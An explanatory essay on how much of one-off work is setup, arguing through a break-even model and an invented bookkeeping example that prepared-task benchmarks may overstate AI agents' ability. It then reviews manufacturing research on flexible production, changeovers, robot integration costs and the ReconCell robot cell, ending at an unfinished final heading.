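# Measuring AI agents on one-off tasks where setup is most of the work

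## What is a one-off task, and what counts as setup?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. In most benchmarks, people have already written out the task, supplied the files and prepared a working computer. In much paid work, however, someone does a job once, in a form that will not recur, and spends a large part of the time finding out what the client wants, collecting information and getting software to run. Such a job is a one-off task, and the preparation is its setup. Whether benchmark scores overstate what agents can do on such work depends on how much of it is setup and how good agents are at setup.

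A small firm might move its accounts from Xero to QuickBooks Online, another bookkeeping program. According to *Convert from Xero to QuickBooks Online*, a help page from QuickBooks' maker, Intuit, the project takes a few days to a few weeks, depending on the work before and after the transfer. The program that converts the data runs for between a few minutes and several hours.

Several kinds of work fill the remaining time. Somebody has to decide which records to move. Two fiscal years of records move for free, older years and inventory cost extra, and budgets, payroll details and fixed-asset records do not move at all. Somebody has to know the firm's books well enough to tell whether any system accounts have been renamed, because the converter may put those accounts in the wrong place. Whoever does the conversion needs the right role in Xero and administrator rights in QuickBooks. The new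 company file must contain no transactions, and its tax setting must be off. Somebody has to reconcile the old books against the bank's records, and the bookkeeper has to export reports to compare with the result.

All of this is setup, meaning everything that must happen before the main work can start: specifying the task, gathering context, getting access and configuring tools. Run work is the rest, and it would have to be repeated for each further unit of the same job. Intuit gives no breakdown of the hours, so the figures in this example are invented. A bookkeeper spends 3 hours agreeing with the owner what to move, 1 hour on permissions and settings, and 10 hours reconciling the books and exporting reports. The transfer and the checks afterwards take 6 hours. Setup therefore takes 14 of the 20 hours, or 70 per cent.

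What counts as setup depends on what one considers the main work. Shopify's *QuickBooks Desktop POS migration and integration checklist* covers a similar move, from one shop till system to another, and gives average times for each stage. Migrating the data takes 45 minutes to 4 hours. The other stages, from opening the account to getting ready to sell, take 3.75 to 4.5 hours in total. The migration is the main work for a contractor hired to move the data, but the entire checklist is setup for the shopkeeper, whose main work is selling things.

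Whether a task is one-off also depends on who does it. A small firm rarely changes its accounting software, perhaps only once. Dataswitcher, which runs the converter for Intuit, specialises in such moves and has built a tool for them. But the state of each client's books is one-off even for Dataswitcher. Intuit leaves that part to the client and advises bringing in an accounting professional.

### How tests of agents describe a task

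Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task in its engineering guidance as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". Under that definition, someone has fully specified the task before the agent begins. The agent works in an environment, meaning the computer, files, software and accounts it can use. A scaffold is the software that connects the model to that environment, gives it tools and runs its loop of steps.

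Many comparisons of agents use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

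METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks behind these figures as self-contained and well-specified. The people who set the human times generally get the same instructions as the agents and have little context, meaning background knowledge about a project, client or codebase. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Such people are low-context workers, while equally skilled colleagues who already know the project are high-context workers. Because low-context workers set the human times, METR's task lengths probably include some time spent learning the background, which is part of setup, but they exclude the time someone spent deciding what the task should be.

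### What setup costs

Suppose a job comes in n units. Setup takes S hours, once, and each unit takes v hours of run work. Then:

- the total is S + nv
- the average per unit is v + S/n
- the setup share is S/(S + nv)

The term S/n is the reason repetition makes work cheap. With a hundred units, each carries a hundredth of the setup. With one unit there is nothing to spread the setup over, and the job carries all of it. (A large n is different from a long task. METR draws the same distinction when it counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.)

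The same sums show when automation pays. Automating a job usually costs more at the start and less per unit, so it wins when

S_auto + n × v_auto < S_human + n × v_human

and, after collecting the terms in n, when

n > (S_auto − S_human) / (v_human − v_auto)

This holds only if v_auto is smaller than v_human. If automation takes more setup and more time per unit, it takes longer overall however many units there are.

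In a hypothetical example, a person needs 2 hours to prepare and 3 hours per unit, while an automated system needs 40 hours of setup and half an hour per unit. Automation takes 38 more hours to set up but saves 2.5 hours per unit. The break-even point is 38 / 2.5 = 15.2 units, so automation takes less total time for 16 units or more.

| Units | Hours by hand | Hours automated | Setup share, automated |
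|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40.5 | 99% |
| 5 | 17 | 42.5 | 94% |
| 15 | 47 | 47.5 | 84% |
| 16 | 50 | 48 | 83% |
| 50 | 152 | 65 | 62% |

In the row for a single unit, making the machine faster barely helps. Even if its run work took no time, the job would still need 40 hours of setup, against the person's 5 hours for the whole job. Cutting the setup from 40 hours to 4 would bring the total to 4.5 and make automation worthwhile the first time. A general-purpose agent that takes instructions in ordinary language might make that cut possible, so its skill at setup matters more for one-off work than its speed once everything is in place.

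Economic models of AI adoption divide costs in much the same way. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), fixed costs determine whether adopting AI makes sense for a firm at all, and variable costs determine the trade-off between AI and human labour on a given task. *Enterprise Representation Simplification (ERS)* (2026), on simplifying how companies represent their information, gives the same break-even rule in terms of time, where the time to break even is the one-time cost divided by the saving per period.

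The per-unit figure for an agent, v_auto, is easy to set too low. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts what it takes to get an acceptable result, including computing for retries and human time for review and correction. If an agent finishes in ten minutes but a person then spends two hours checking its work, v_auto is more than two hours.

Researchers have measured break-even points for older kinds of automation. In *Estimating Return on Investment for GUI Test Automation Frameworks*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2019) studied a Swedish company whose testers checked its web application mostly by hand, following written protocols. One manual round of six protocols took 75 minutes. Automating the six took about 20 hours with one tool and 38 with another. The researchers then ran the automated tests on a year of the application's past versions and timed every repair. Compared with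 weekly testing by hand, the tool that was quicker to set up broke even after about 18 weeks and the slower one after about 36. With both tools, setup made up roughly 87 per cent of the time spent on automation to that point.

The formula comes close to these results. Repairs averaged 10.5 minutes per version with the first tool and 7.2 with the second, which gives break-even points of about 19 and 34 rounds. The company tested by hand four times a year, though it wanted automation so that it could test much more often. At four rounds a year, 18 rounds would take four and a half years. Automation can be slow to break even at large firms too. *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* (2016) put the time at about 180 weeks for the defence company Saab, if staff maintained the tests regularly.

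### One-off work and heavy setup are separate properties

Being one-off and being heavy in setup are separate properties, though people often confuse them, and all four combinations occur. In the model, whether a task is one-off depends on n, and whether it is heavy in setup depends on how S compares with v.

| | Light setup | Heavy setup |
|---|---|---|
| **One-off** | Solving a maths puzzle whose statement contains everything needed | Moving a firm's accounts to new software |
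| **Repeated** | Typing addresses from paper forms into a spreadsheet | Running automated software tests every week |

The puzzle is a one-off task because nobody needs it solved twice, but a person can start on it within a minute, so a benchmark made of such puzzles leaves out almost none of the work. The software tests took days to prepare, but the company could spread those days over every later round. Only the accounts job has both a large S and an n of one. Factories that make many different items in small numbers, called high-mix, low-volume production, face a milder form of the same difficulty every time they switch products.

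The setup share alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. A share of 80 per cent can mean one unit whose setup took four times as long as its run work, or ten units with a single setup that took forty times as long as the run work on each. An evaluator who wants to know how a test relates to real jobs needs S, v and n separately.

### When leaving out setup flatters an agent

A success rate on prepared tasks gives too favourable a picture of an agent's ability on real jobs if three conditions hold together:

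1. Setup is a large share of the real work.
2. The test's designers do the setup for the agent.
3. Agents are worse at setup, relative to people, than they are at run work.

The share of work that is setup varies from job to job, as the puzzle and the accounts show, so no single correction will fit every benchmark. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe in *DeployBench* that evaluations of agents in software engineering and research often assume a computer with the necessary software already installed and configured. The benchmark's designers usually specify the task and grant access as well.

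The argument depends on the comparison with people, which is the hardest condition to establish. The gap between agents and people has to be wider on setup than on run work, and measuring that requires results for both groups on both parts. A low agent score on setup tasks is not enough, because people may find the same tasks hard.

A test with the setup already done can overstate an agent's ability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people succeed at the setup of a job 90 per cent of the time and, once it is in place, succeed at the run work 90 per cent of the time. They complete the whole job in 81 per cent of attempts. An agent that also scores 90 per cent on the run work appears level with people on the prepared test. If it manages the setup only 45 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job in about 40 per cent of attempts, half as often as people do. If it matches people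 on setup, it completes the whole job in 81 per cent of attempts, and the prepared test was accurate.

Even in that second case, the agent's success rate drops from 90 to 81 per cent. The rate for people drops by the same amount, because a longer job gives anyone more chances to fail. The 90 per cent figure would still be the wrong forecast for the whole job, but only because the whole job is longer. Job length matters for time horizons too. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can move the firm's accounts should compare its horizon with the full 20 hours in the invented breakdown, not just the 6 hours of run work.

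When setup is a large share of the job and the designers do it, the test leaves out much of the labour the job requires. It need not overstate agents' ability, though, if they are no worse at setup than at the rest. If the firm gives an agent only the transfer and the checks, a bookkeeper still has to do 14 of the 20 hours of work, so even a perfect agent that needed no supervision would save the firm at most 30 per cent of the labour. If agents are better at setup than at run work, relative to people, a prepared test would understate what they can do.

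## What did factory research find about making many products in small numbers?

Long before anyone tested AI agents, factories had to deal with the cost of setup, especially those that made many products in small numbers. In the 1980s, many manufacturers expected programmable machines to solve this problem. Researchers then compared plants to see whether the machines had solved it, and what else made some plants better than others at switching products.

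### From job shop to continuous flow

Robert Hayes and Steven Wheelwright published an influential way of classifying factories, the product-process matrix, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1979. One dimension is the product, which ranges from customised items in low volumes to standard goods in high volumes. The other is the process, which ranges from the job shop, where each order takes its own route between general-purpose machines, to continuous flow, where material runs through fixed equipment without stopping.

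| Process | Products that suit it | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Job shop | Customised, often one of a kind | Commercial printer |
| Batch production | Many products in low volumes | Maker of heavy equipment |
| Assembly line | A few main products in high volumes | Car plant |
| Continuous flow | One standard product in very high volumes | Sugar refinery |

These four pairings form the diagonal of the matrix, and Hayes and Wheelwright argued that companies do well when their products and processes match like this. A printing company with an assembly line would have to rebuild it for every wedding invitation. A refinery organised as a job shop would pay skilled people to make the same decisions every day. A company can also choose a more rigid process than its products need, which puts it below the diagonal. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of their second article,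 this cuts costs further but may leave the company too inflexible when its products change.

Factories that made many products in small numbers usually relied on general-purpose machines and skilled machinists. An undated course text from the University of Texas at Austin explains why. To make a part, a person or a machine has to fetch the right workpiece, load it, choose the tool, set the speed, control the motion, change tools in the right order and unload the part. A mass producer can buy a machine built to do all this for one kind of part, but in a small-batch shop that machine would be idle most of the time. Small-batch shops therefore bought lathes and drills that could make almost anything, and relied on machinists to choose the tools and set the machines.

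Under this arrangement, machinists spent much of their time setting up for the next operation, and according to the same text, machines were making parts only 3 to 10 per cent of the time. Shops accepted this because, by the break-even formula, special machines would not have recovered their cost at such small volumes.

*A Review of the High-Mix, Low-Volume Manufacturing Industry* (Gan, Musa and Yap, 2023) reports that most high-mix, low-volume production still takes place in job shops. Few are pure job shops, because orders often move in one main direction even when their exact routes differ. The review also distinguishes two kinds of customising firm. Some make customised products repeatedly under a contract, so they can spread their preparation over the life of the contract. Others complete each order individually, with little repetition and no committed customer, which is closer to one-off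 work.

### Range, mobility and uniformity

The matrix shows which process suits which product, but it offers no measure of how well a plant copes with variety. In 1994 David Upton of Harvard Business School proposed a way to describe that. Upton defined flexibility as the ability to change or react with little penalty in time, effort, cost or performance, and divided it into three dimensions:

- Range is how many different things a plant can do, or how far apart they are.
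- Mobility is how cheaply the plant moves from one of them to another.
- Uniformity is how evenly it performs across all of them.

A plant can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. Here are invented figures for two machine shops:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Range: kinds of part | 60 | 15 |
| Mobility: time per changeover | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Uniformity: parts per hour, slowest kind to fastest | 18 to 22 | 10 to 40 |

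North leads on range and uniformity and South on mobility, so the better shop for a customer depends on the order. Suppose both can make a certain part, North at 20 an hour and South at 10, its slowest rate. For an order of 10 parts, North needs 90 minutes of changeover and 30 minutes of production, or two hours. South needs 10 minutes of changeover and an hour of production, so it finishes 50 minutes sooner. For an order of 100 parts, North takes six and a half hours and South more than ten. Even at its slowest rate, South is quicker for orders of up to 26 parts. But its quick changeovers don't help a customer who wants something outside the 15 kinds of part it makes.

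Upton's dimensions apply to AI agents too. A benchmark with many kinds of task gives evidence about an agent's range and, if its makers publish separate scores for each kind, about its uniformity. If people prepare every task in advance, the benchmark gives very little evidence about mobility, which matters most when each job differs from the last.

### Internal and external setup

Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer, worked on mobility. His 1985 book describes a method called SMED, short for single-minute exchange of die. A die is the shaped tool a press uses to form metal, and "single-minute" means a single-digit number of minutes, so the aim is a changeover in under ten. The University of Texas at Austin text dates the method to the 1950s and connects it with the price of land in Japan. Quick changeovers made small batches economical, which let firms use less space for stock.

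The method distinguishes between two kinds of setup. Workers can do internal setup, such as taking out the old die, only while the machine is stopped. They can do external setup, such as fetching the next die, while the machine is still making the previous product. In many factories, workers did both kinds with the machine stopped because nobody had separated them.

Shingo's method begins with watching a changeover and timing every step. Three stages follow:

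1. Separate the two kinds of setup, and do everything external before the machine stops.
2. Convert internal steps into external ones. If workers heat a mould on the machine, for instance, they can heat it elsewhere first.
3. Streamline what is left, with clamps in place of bolts, for example, or fixed stops that make adjustment unnecessary.

Suppose a changeover takes four hours, all with the press stopped. Workers spend 70 minutes fetching the die, tools and paperwork, 60 minutes heating the die, 50 minutes removing the old die and fitting the new one, and 60 minutes adjusting it and making trial parts. At the first stage, they fetch everything before stopping the press. At the second, they also heat the die beforehand. At the third, clamps cut the removal and fitting to 6 minutes, and fixed stops cut the adjustment to 3 minutes.

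| | Press stopped (minutes) | Work done beforehand (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| After separating | 170 | 70 | 240 |
| After converting | 110 | 130 | 240 |
| After streamlining | 9 | 130 | 139 |

In this example, the first two stages more than halve the time the press stands still, but the total work stays at 240 minutes. By the end, the stoppage has fallen by 96 per cent and the total work by 42 per cent. Someone who timed only the press would record a changeover of nine minutes and miss the 130 minutes that other people spent preparing for it.

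The factory still gains, because the press keeps producing during those 130 minutes. But this works only if somebody knows what the next job will be and the machine has other work in the meantime. Neither condition holds when a customer arrives with an unexpected job and the press is idle. If one worker then does all the steps in turn, the customer waits 139 minutes before production starts. One-off work is often like this, because nobody can lay out the tools for a job before knowing what it is. Most agent benchmarks treat setup as external in Shingo's sense, since people finish it before the test begins.

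Factories can also avoid changeovers by grouping similar products. Machines that assemble circuit boards pick components from feeders, which workers have to change when a new board needs different components. *A Review of the High-Mix, Low-Volume Manufacturing Industry* cites research in which changing a single feeder typically took 1 to 5 minutes and each setup took 15 to 25 minutes. If several boards share most of their components, one setup can serve the whole group. Planners want few groups but also few feeder changes, and these aims conflict. Grouping spreads setup over different products much as a large batch spreads it over identical ones, but it only helps when the products have something in common.

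### Did programmable machines make plants flexible?

Programmable machines were expected to do much of the setup themselves. In a flexible manufacturing system, automatic equipment supplies material to a group of computer-controlled work stations. According to the University of Texas at Austin text, such systems raised the share of time machines spent making parts from 3–10 per cent to 50 per cent, and needed only 10 to 30 per cent of the skilled labour of a general machine shop. The text gives the example of Frost, Inc., a small firm with sales of $16 million in 1985. After spending $5.1 million on a system, Frost could switch from one item to another in minutes instead of 12 hours or more.

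The same text lists two problems: the cost of setting up the stations and the technical expertise needed to install and run them. So some of the setup work moved from the daily changeover to the installation. Frost is also only one success, and it later sold automation advice to other companies.

In 1986, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School reached a less encouraging result after comparing flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and Japan. According to *Flexibility and Performance* (Suarez, Cusumano and Fine, 1991), he found that Japanese firms used their systems more fully, while American firms got less flexibility from their investment than they could have. Jaikumar in effect measured flexibility by the variety of parts a system made, which corresponds roughly to range and leaves out the other two dimensions.

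A larger survey three years later did not find that American systems made a narrower set of products. Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, analysed a databank of 799 flexible manufacturing systems in 26 countries, including 167 in Japan and 137 in the United States. The average number of product variants per system was almost the same in the five main Western user countries, a group that included Japan, ranging from 172 in France to 182 in West Germany. Tchijov noted that earlier international comparisons, including one of the United States and Japan, had relied on relatively small samples.

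Other figures in the survey fit Jaikumar's account better. Japanese systems made an average of 104 units per batch, against 128 in the United States and 181 in West Germany. American systems cost an average of $11.7 million and Japanese systems $7.8 million, so the American systems were more expensive and also made larger batches. Tchijov warns against reading too much into either comparison. Some American systems cost more because aerospace companies needed extreme accuracy, and a large average batch may only mean that a system had replaced several mass-production lines. The survey also confirmed reports that the main Japanese producers were going back to simpler systems, usually with three or four machining centres.

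Upton (1997), in *Process Range in Manufacturing*, studied 54 plants that made fine paper to find the sources of their flexibility. The plants differed by a factor of 20 in process range, the ability to accommodate large variations in the process. Larger plants and plants with more computer integration had markedly less range, while plants with newer mechanical equipment and more experienced workers had more. The result for newer equipment contradicted the common view in the industry that newer plants were less flexible.

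Upton had asked a similar question about mobility in *Flexibility as Process Mobility* (1995). Companies often bought computer integration to make operations more flexible, but it either had no significant effect on changeover speed or slowed changeovers. Plant size, operators' length of service and managers' emphasis on flexibility explained most of the variation between plants. Experience had a different effect here, as less experienced operators may have been more flexible. An experienced crew might know how to make more kinds of paper but be slower to change its routine, which is a reason to treat range and mobility separately.

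Neither paper can fully establish what caused what. A large mill that runs the same paper for weeks has little reason to get good at switching, and it may also be better able to afford computer integration. Even so, the more integrated mills had no clear advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers were enough to make a mill good at switching.

Circuit-board plants showed a similar pattern, although programmable equipment was standard there. Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1992), in *An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly*, collected data on 31 plants in Europe, Japan and the United States through questionnaires, telephone interviews with staff at every plant and visits to 16 of them. The least varied plant made two kinds of board, while another made 2,002 models in 300 sizes. More automated plants tended to be less flexible. Plants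 did better when workers took a large part in solving problems, when relations with suppliers were close and when wage schemes were flexible.

Plants that reused components across board designs could also make a wider mix of products and introduce new ones more easily, perhaps because fewer feeders had to change. Suarez and colleagues found no apparent penalty in cost or quality for plants with a wide mix, though a manager relying only on the product-process matrix might have expected one.

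### What people and organisation contributed

The clearest evidence on workers comes from clothing factories. *Human Resources*, a chapter in a 1990 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes studies that compared matched German and British plants. In the German clothing plants, 80 per cent of sewing-machine operators had completed a two-year apprenticeship. No British firm in the study had an operator with equivalent training. German operators reached full speed on a new style in two days, while British operators typically took several weeks. Most of the Germans, but few of the British, could also start a new operation directly from a technical sketch.

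In the setup model, S for a new style includes the time operators take to learn it. Training cut that time from weeks to days, which faster sewing machines would not have done. Training also affected which machines a firm could use. In the kitchen-cabinet plants, nine-tenths of German shop-floor workers had served three-year apprenticeships and were skilled at using computerised woodworking machinery and linked production lines. British plants had hardly any fully linked lines, mainly because managers feared that one faulty machine would stop all the others.

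German labour productivity was 60 to 130 per cent higher across the matched studies, but training was not the only difference. German school leavers, especially the less academic ones, were better at mathematics. German clothing firms had also chosen to make short runs of expensive garments, so their operators had more practice at changing styles. That practice may explain some of the gap, although the training also made short runs workable.

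Car plants provide a test of whether variety itself requires more labour. *Product Variety and Manufacturing Performance* (MacDuffie, Sethuraman and Fisher, 1996) used data from 70 assembly plants around the world and measured performance as total labour productivity and quality as perceived by consumers. It distinguished three levels of variety: fundamental (such as the number of basic models), intermediate (which it called parts complexity) and peripheral (such as optional equipment).

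Parts complexity persistently reduced productivity, but other kinds of variety did not do so consistently. Plants with lean production, which combines small stocks with teams of workers trained for several jobs, could handle more variety with less loss of labour productivity than traditional mass-production plants. MacDuffie and colleagues thus found an advantage from how plants organised their work, whereas the paper and circuit-board studies had found little or no advantage from computers and automation.

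Fisher and Ittner (1999) studied the effects of product variety using data from one General Motors assembly plant, in Wilmington, Delaware, and a simulation of a more general assembly line. Day-to-day variability in the number of options raised total labour hours per car, but the average number of options had no significant effect. This may be because a plant can staff and equip its line for cars that always have many options, but has more trouble planning for a number that changes every day. The finding is discouraging for one-off work, because a worker or agent that never gets the same job twice has little chance to plan.

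### How far the evidence reaches

The studies together support the limited conclusion that buying flexible equipment did not by itself make production flexible. Equipment did help in some plants. Frost cut its changeovers from hours to minutes, and newer machinery widened the range of paper that mills could make. *Flexibility Ratios and Manufacturing Strategy* (1994) found that, among plants installing new automation, those that made flexibility a strategic aim were significantly more likely to have short changeovers for each family of parts. The machines seem to have helped where managers had decided what they wanted from them and arranged the work to suit.

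Jaikumar similarly argued, in a monograph on process control since about 1800, that each major advance in manufacturing required machinery, organisation, scale and product line to change together. General Motors' experience with flexible automation in the 1980s is an example. Suarez and colleagues call it largely disappointing and contrast it with the company's joint venture with Toyota, which relied more on changes in how people worked.

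But researchers disagreed about what they were measuring. The simplest measure of flexibility is the number of products a plant makes, but a bakery with ten kinds of bread roll may be less flexible than one that makes rolls and wedding cakes. Suarez and colleagues therefore counted board models, board sizes, the range of component densities and the categories of product that used the boards. They combined the four into a single index using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation. The index is more complete than a count of products, but it doesn't correspond to anything one could observe in a factory.

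The choice of measure can change how factories rank. *Flexibility Ratios and Manufacturing Strategy* found that common measures of flexibility were independent of one another, so a plant's rank on one does little to predict its rank on another. The same problem appears between countries in Tchijov's survey, where Japan and the United States look similar in number of product variants but different in batch size. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from their measures rather than from the factories.

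The samples are also small. With 31 circuit-board plants or 54 paper mills, a researcher can compare only a few causes at a time. The 31 plants belonged to just 14 electronics firms, nearly all large companies that took part in programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The plants supplied other parts of their companies, which shielded them from competition. Suarez and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as a reference point for other industries.

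Newer research has not filled the gap. *A Review of the High-Mix, Low-Volume Manufacturing Industry* covers 152 documents from 2000 to October 2022, and 63 per cent of them are about managing production and operations, especially planning and scheduling. Much of this work is mathematical models and simulations. Tests in real factories were rare outside production planning, and most were in the electronics and semiconductor industries. The review included only work that used the term "high-mix, low-volume", so it may have missed relevant studies. It reports that manual assembly remains an economical and reliable way to make such products, partly because of the cost of setting up and maintaining automated systems.

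Most of the plant data are more than 25 years old. A machine tool of the 1980s needed a specialist to program each new part, whereas an AI agent might do much of its own setup. The plant studies cannot show whether it will, but they give a reason to measure changeovers directly, because the more automated circuit-board plants were less flexible even though their machines were programmable.

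## Why did robots reach small batches last?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that can weld, lift or assemble, depending on the tool at its end. For about 50 years, most robotics and automation went into high-volume production with little variety, according to an industry speaker in an article from AMT, an American manufacturing technology association. Yet a robot's versatility might seem ideal for factories that make many products in small numbers.

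Variety limited the use of robots even in car plants. *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016) noted that Audi made its A3 in 6 million different configurations. Carmakers had fully automated welding and basic painting, which vary little between cars, but not final assembly, where the variations come together. The paper named one-off manufacturing as a goal for future research.

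### Where the money goes

A robot needs a workcell, which may include conveyors, a camera, a control system and a fence to protect workers. Many manufacturers hire an integrator, a company that designs the cell, programs the robot and connects it to the rest of the line. Christensen and colleagues estimated, as a rule of thumb, that the robot accounts for 30 per cent of the cost of such a system, auxiliary hardware for 20 per cent and software for 50 per cent.

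Later estimates put the robot's share of the cost even lower. *Manufacturing in America* (2020), by Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, cites companies as saying that the purchase price was about a quarter of the cost of installing a robot. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), by Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, reports one large robot maker's statement that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. If integration covers everything except the robot, the robot's share is 17 to 20 per cent. The dollar figures below assume an invented price of $50,000 for the arm.

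| Estimate | Robot's share | Total cost | Saving if the arm's price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | 30% | $167,000 | 15% |
| Berger and colleagues | 25% | $200,000 | 12.5% |
| Robot maker in Sanneman and colleagues | 17–20% | $250,000–300,000 | 8–10% |

These are practitioners' estimates rather than audited accounts, and practitioners may draw the line between hardware and integration differently. But under any of these estimates, cheaper arms do little for a small manufacturer. Reusing the arm does not help much either. Under the middle estimate, a second job that keeps the arm but needs everything else redone still costs $150,000, which adds $1.50 to each part in a run of 100,000 and $150 to each part in a run of 1,000.

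Installation may have become cheaper since then. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Helper (2026) quoted the chief executive of Formic, which installs robots, as saying the company had cut deployment costs by about 60 per cent, mostly through experience at more than 100 facilities. The figure is the company's own and has no breakdown, but the explanation is plausible because an installer can apply what it learns across many customers, even if each needs only one cell. AMT reports that the robot maker ABB claims its simulation software can cut setup and commissioning time by up to 80 per cent, though that is the best case.

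### What companies wanted from robots

Sanneman and colleagues interviewed four robot makers, two applied research institutes and three large manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. All nine wanted more flexible robots. Interviewees connected flexibility with high-mix, low-volume production in five interviews and with faster integration in five. Three mentioned cells and lines that a factory could rearrange, and two mentioned reusing robots. The researchers warn against treating these counts as a measure of importance. They interviewed no small manufacturers that used robots, so the evidence on small firms' needs is second-hand.

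The interviews show why a reprogrammable arm often does only one job. A manufacturer may have to bring the integrator back to make even a slight change to a line. One company's vision system stopped working after small changes to the parts, and the company said a minor change in lighting could also stop it. A new part can require a different gripper and then a new layout for the whole cell. A carmaker said it was often cheaper to throw away all the robots on a line than to reuse them. Another manufacturer said automation made sense only for large numbers of items, because lines took so long to set up.

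The companies asked for robots that line workers could reprogram, standard connections between machines, interchangeable modules and more accurate simulations. One robot maker counted 17 to 20 communication protocols in use across the industry. Four companies separately described the aim as programming the task rather than the robot.

The carmaker doubted that easy programming would be enough. It needed robots that could run almost around the clock for at least seven years, and the new easy-to-program arms were not robust enough. It also found flexibility hard to quantify and therefore hard to include in a profitability calculation. Factory researchers had the same problem decades earlier, when a plant's flexibility ranking depended on which measure they chose.

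### Why small manufacturers have few robots

Between 2018 and 2020, Berger and colleagues visited 44 manufacturers in the United States, 34 of them with fewer than 500 employees. They had read forecasts that many robots would replace workers and were surprised to find so few. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105 robots after Japanese suppliers bought it and brought it into their networks. Its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. The researchers counted five robot purchases in five years across all the other small and mid-sized firms.

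One of the owners of Gent Machine Co, which has 55 employees, said in Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized factories* (2021) that "robots make total sense" for big factories that make the same thing every day, "but not for us".

Several owners told Berger and colleagues that they would like a robot but never won an order large enough to justify one. A supplier to Tesla would have bought one if the owner had known four years earlier how much Tesla would order. The break-even formula depends on n, the number of units, which small suppliers often learn only afterwards. The few firms with robots used them for a single operation. One firm in Arizona took almost seven years to find an operation that its robot could do well, a delay it blamed on "hubris".

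Almost all of these firms had bought other equipment or software in the previous five years, including computer-controlled machine tools, so they were not opposed to new machines. One family firm ran these new tools next to machines from the 1940s. The old machines were more precise and produced more, but each job took about 20 hours to set up and needed a very experienced machinist. Less experienced workers could often set up the new ones in a few hours.

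Suppose an old machine makes 60 parts an hour after 20 hours of setup, and a new one makes 30 an hour after 3 hours. The new machine finishes first on any order of fewer than 1,020 parts. Small manufacturers bought automation when it reduced setup, which suggests that setup was a large part of their objection to robots.

The visits covered three states, and more than half the companies came from an earlier research project, so the count is not a national rate. The obstacles seem to have lasted, though. Helper told Congress in April 2026 that small manufacturers still lacked technical staff, finance and customers who would commit to large enough volumes. (Helper had been a member of the earlier research team, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.)

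### ReconCell: a robot cell designed for changeovers

ReconCell, a European Union project that ended in 2019, tried to make robots worthwhile for small firms by reducing the work of setting them up. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, ReconCell's target for a small batch was about 1,000 units, which is small for a robot but far more than a one-off job.

Gašpar, Deniša and colleagues (2020) describe the cell in *Smart hardware integration with advanced robot programming technologies for efficient reconfiguration*. The cell's steel frame is easy to take apart and rebuild. Equipment plugs into it through connectors that carry power, data and compressed air, and the robot can change its own tools.

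The most unusual components are the fixtures, which hold a part still while the robot works on it. Designing and making fixtures can account for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of a manufacturing system. ReconCell's fixtures have adjustable legs with brakes but no motors. To prepare for a different part, the robot grips the fixture, releases the brakes, moves the top to a new position and locks it again. This lets one set of fixtures hold many shapes without the factory paying for extra motors.

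Workers program the robot's movements by demonstration, guiding the arm by hand and pressing a button on it to save a position. The software stores each movement under a name, and a separate program calls up the named movements in order. If a part changes, the worker can record one movement again without changing the program. Somebody still has to write the program in a simplified scripting language. Gašpar and colleagues measured setup as a whole, so their results do not show how much of the saving came from demonstration.

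The team estimated setup times from the first and last changes to the code for three products:

| Product | Setup |
|---|---|
| Electronic device | 15 days |
| Gripper for mounting glass | 40 days |
| Airport runway lights | 61 days, including the Christmas holidays |

Hardware affected these times most, because every product needed new tools or modules. The team estimated that designing the cell and programming the task would usually take 2 to 4 days if all the hardware were ready. In that lower estimate, making the hardware is counted as what Shingo called external setup, which is possible only if someone knows in advance what the job will need.

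Once a product was set up, changeovers were fast. The cell switched between variants of a product automatically within minutes. Switching to another product took tens of minutes and some manual work, provided everything was available. But assembly was slower than in the existing processes. One model of car headlight housing took 2 minutes 25 seconds to assemble, compared with 1 minute 5 seconds in the existing process. A furniture actuator took almost 7 minutes, compared with 1 minute, and the team concluded that the manufacturer would have to redesign the parts.

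The headlight housings came from ELVEZ, a Slovenian company that has to supply spare parts for at least five years after regular production ends. Each model needs its own bulky assembly machine, which ELVEZ stores and brings out a few times a year. According to I4MS's *Assembly of automotive light housings @ ELVEZ*, the ReconCell system cut changeover time from hours to four minutes. If the old changeover took three hours, ReconCell would finish first on orders of fewer than 132 housings, even though it assembles each one more slowly. It also passed a standard quality test for car parts by assembling 40 pairs of headlights in a row without a failure.

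I4MS reports that implementation cost €225,000 and took 469 days, including development of the cell itself. The project estimated that testing and quality assurance would take about a month if all the modules were ready. It did not measure payback, but ELVEZ expected to recover its investment in a year and a half and to save up to €1.6 million over five years. Recovering €225,000 in a year and a half means saving €150,000 a year, less than half the five-year forecast, which averages €320,000 a year. The two forecasts agree only if the savings grow, the full investment was larger than €225,000, or the €1.6 million is a best case.

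### Can a robot learn a new job quickly enough?

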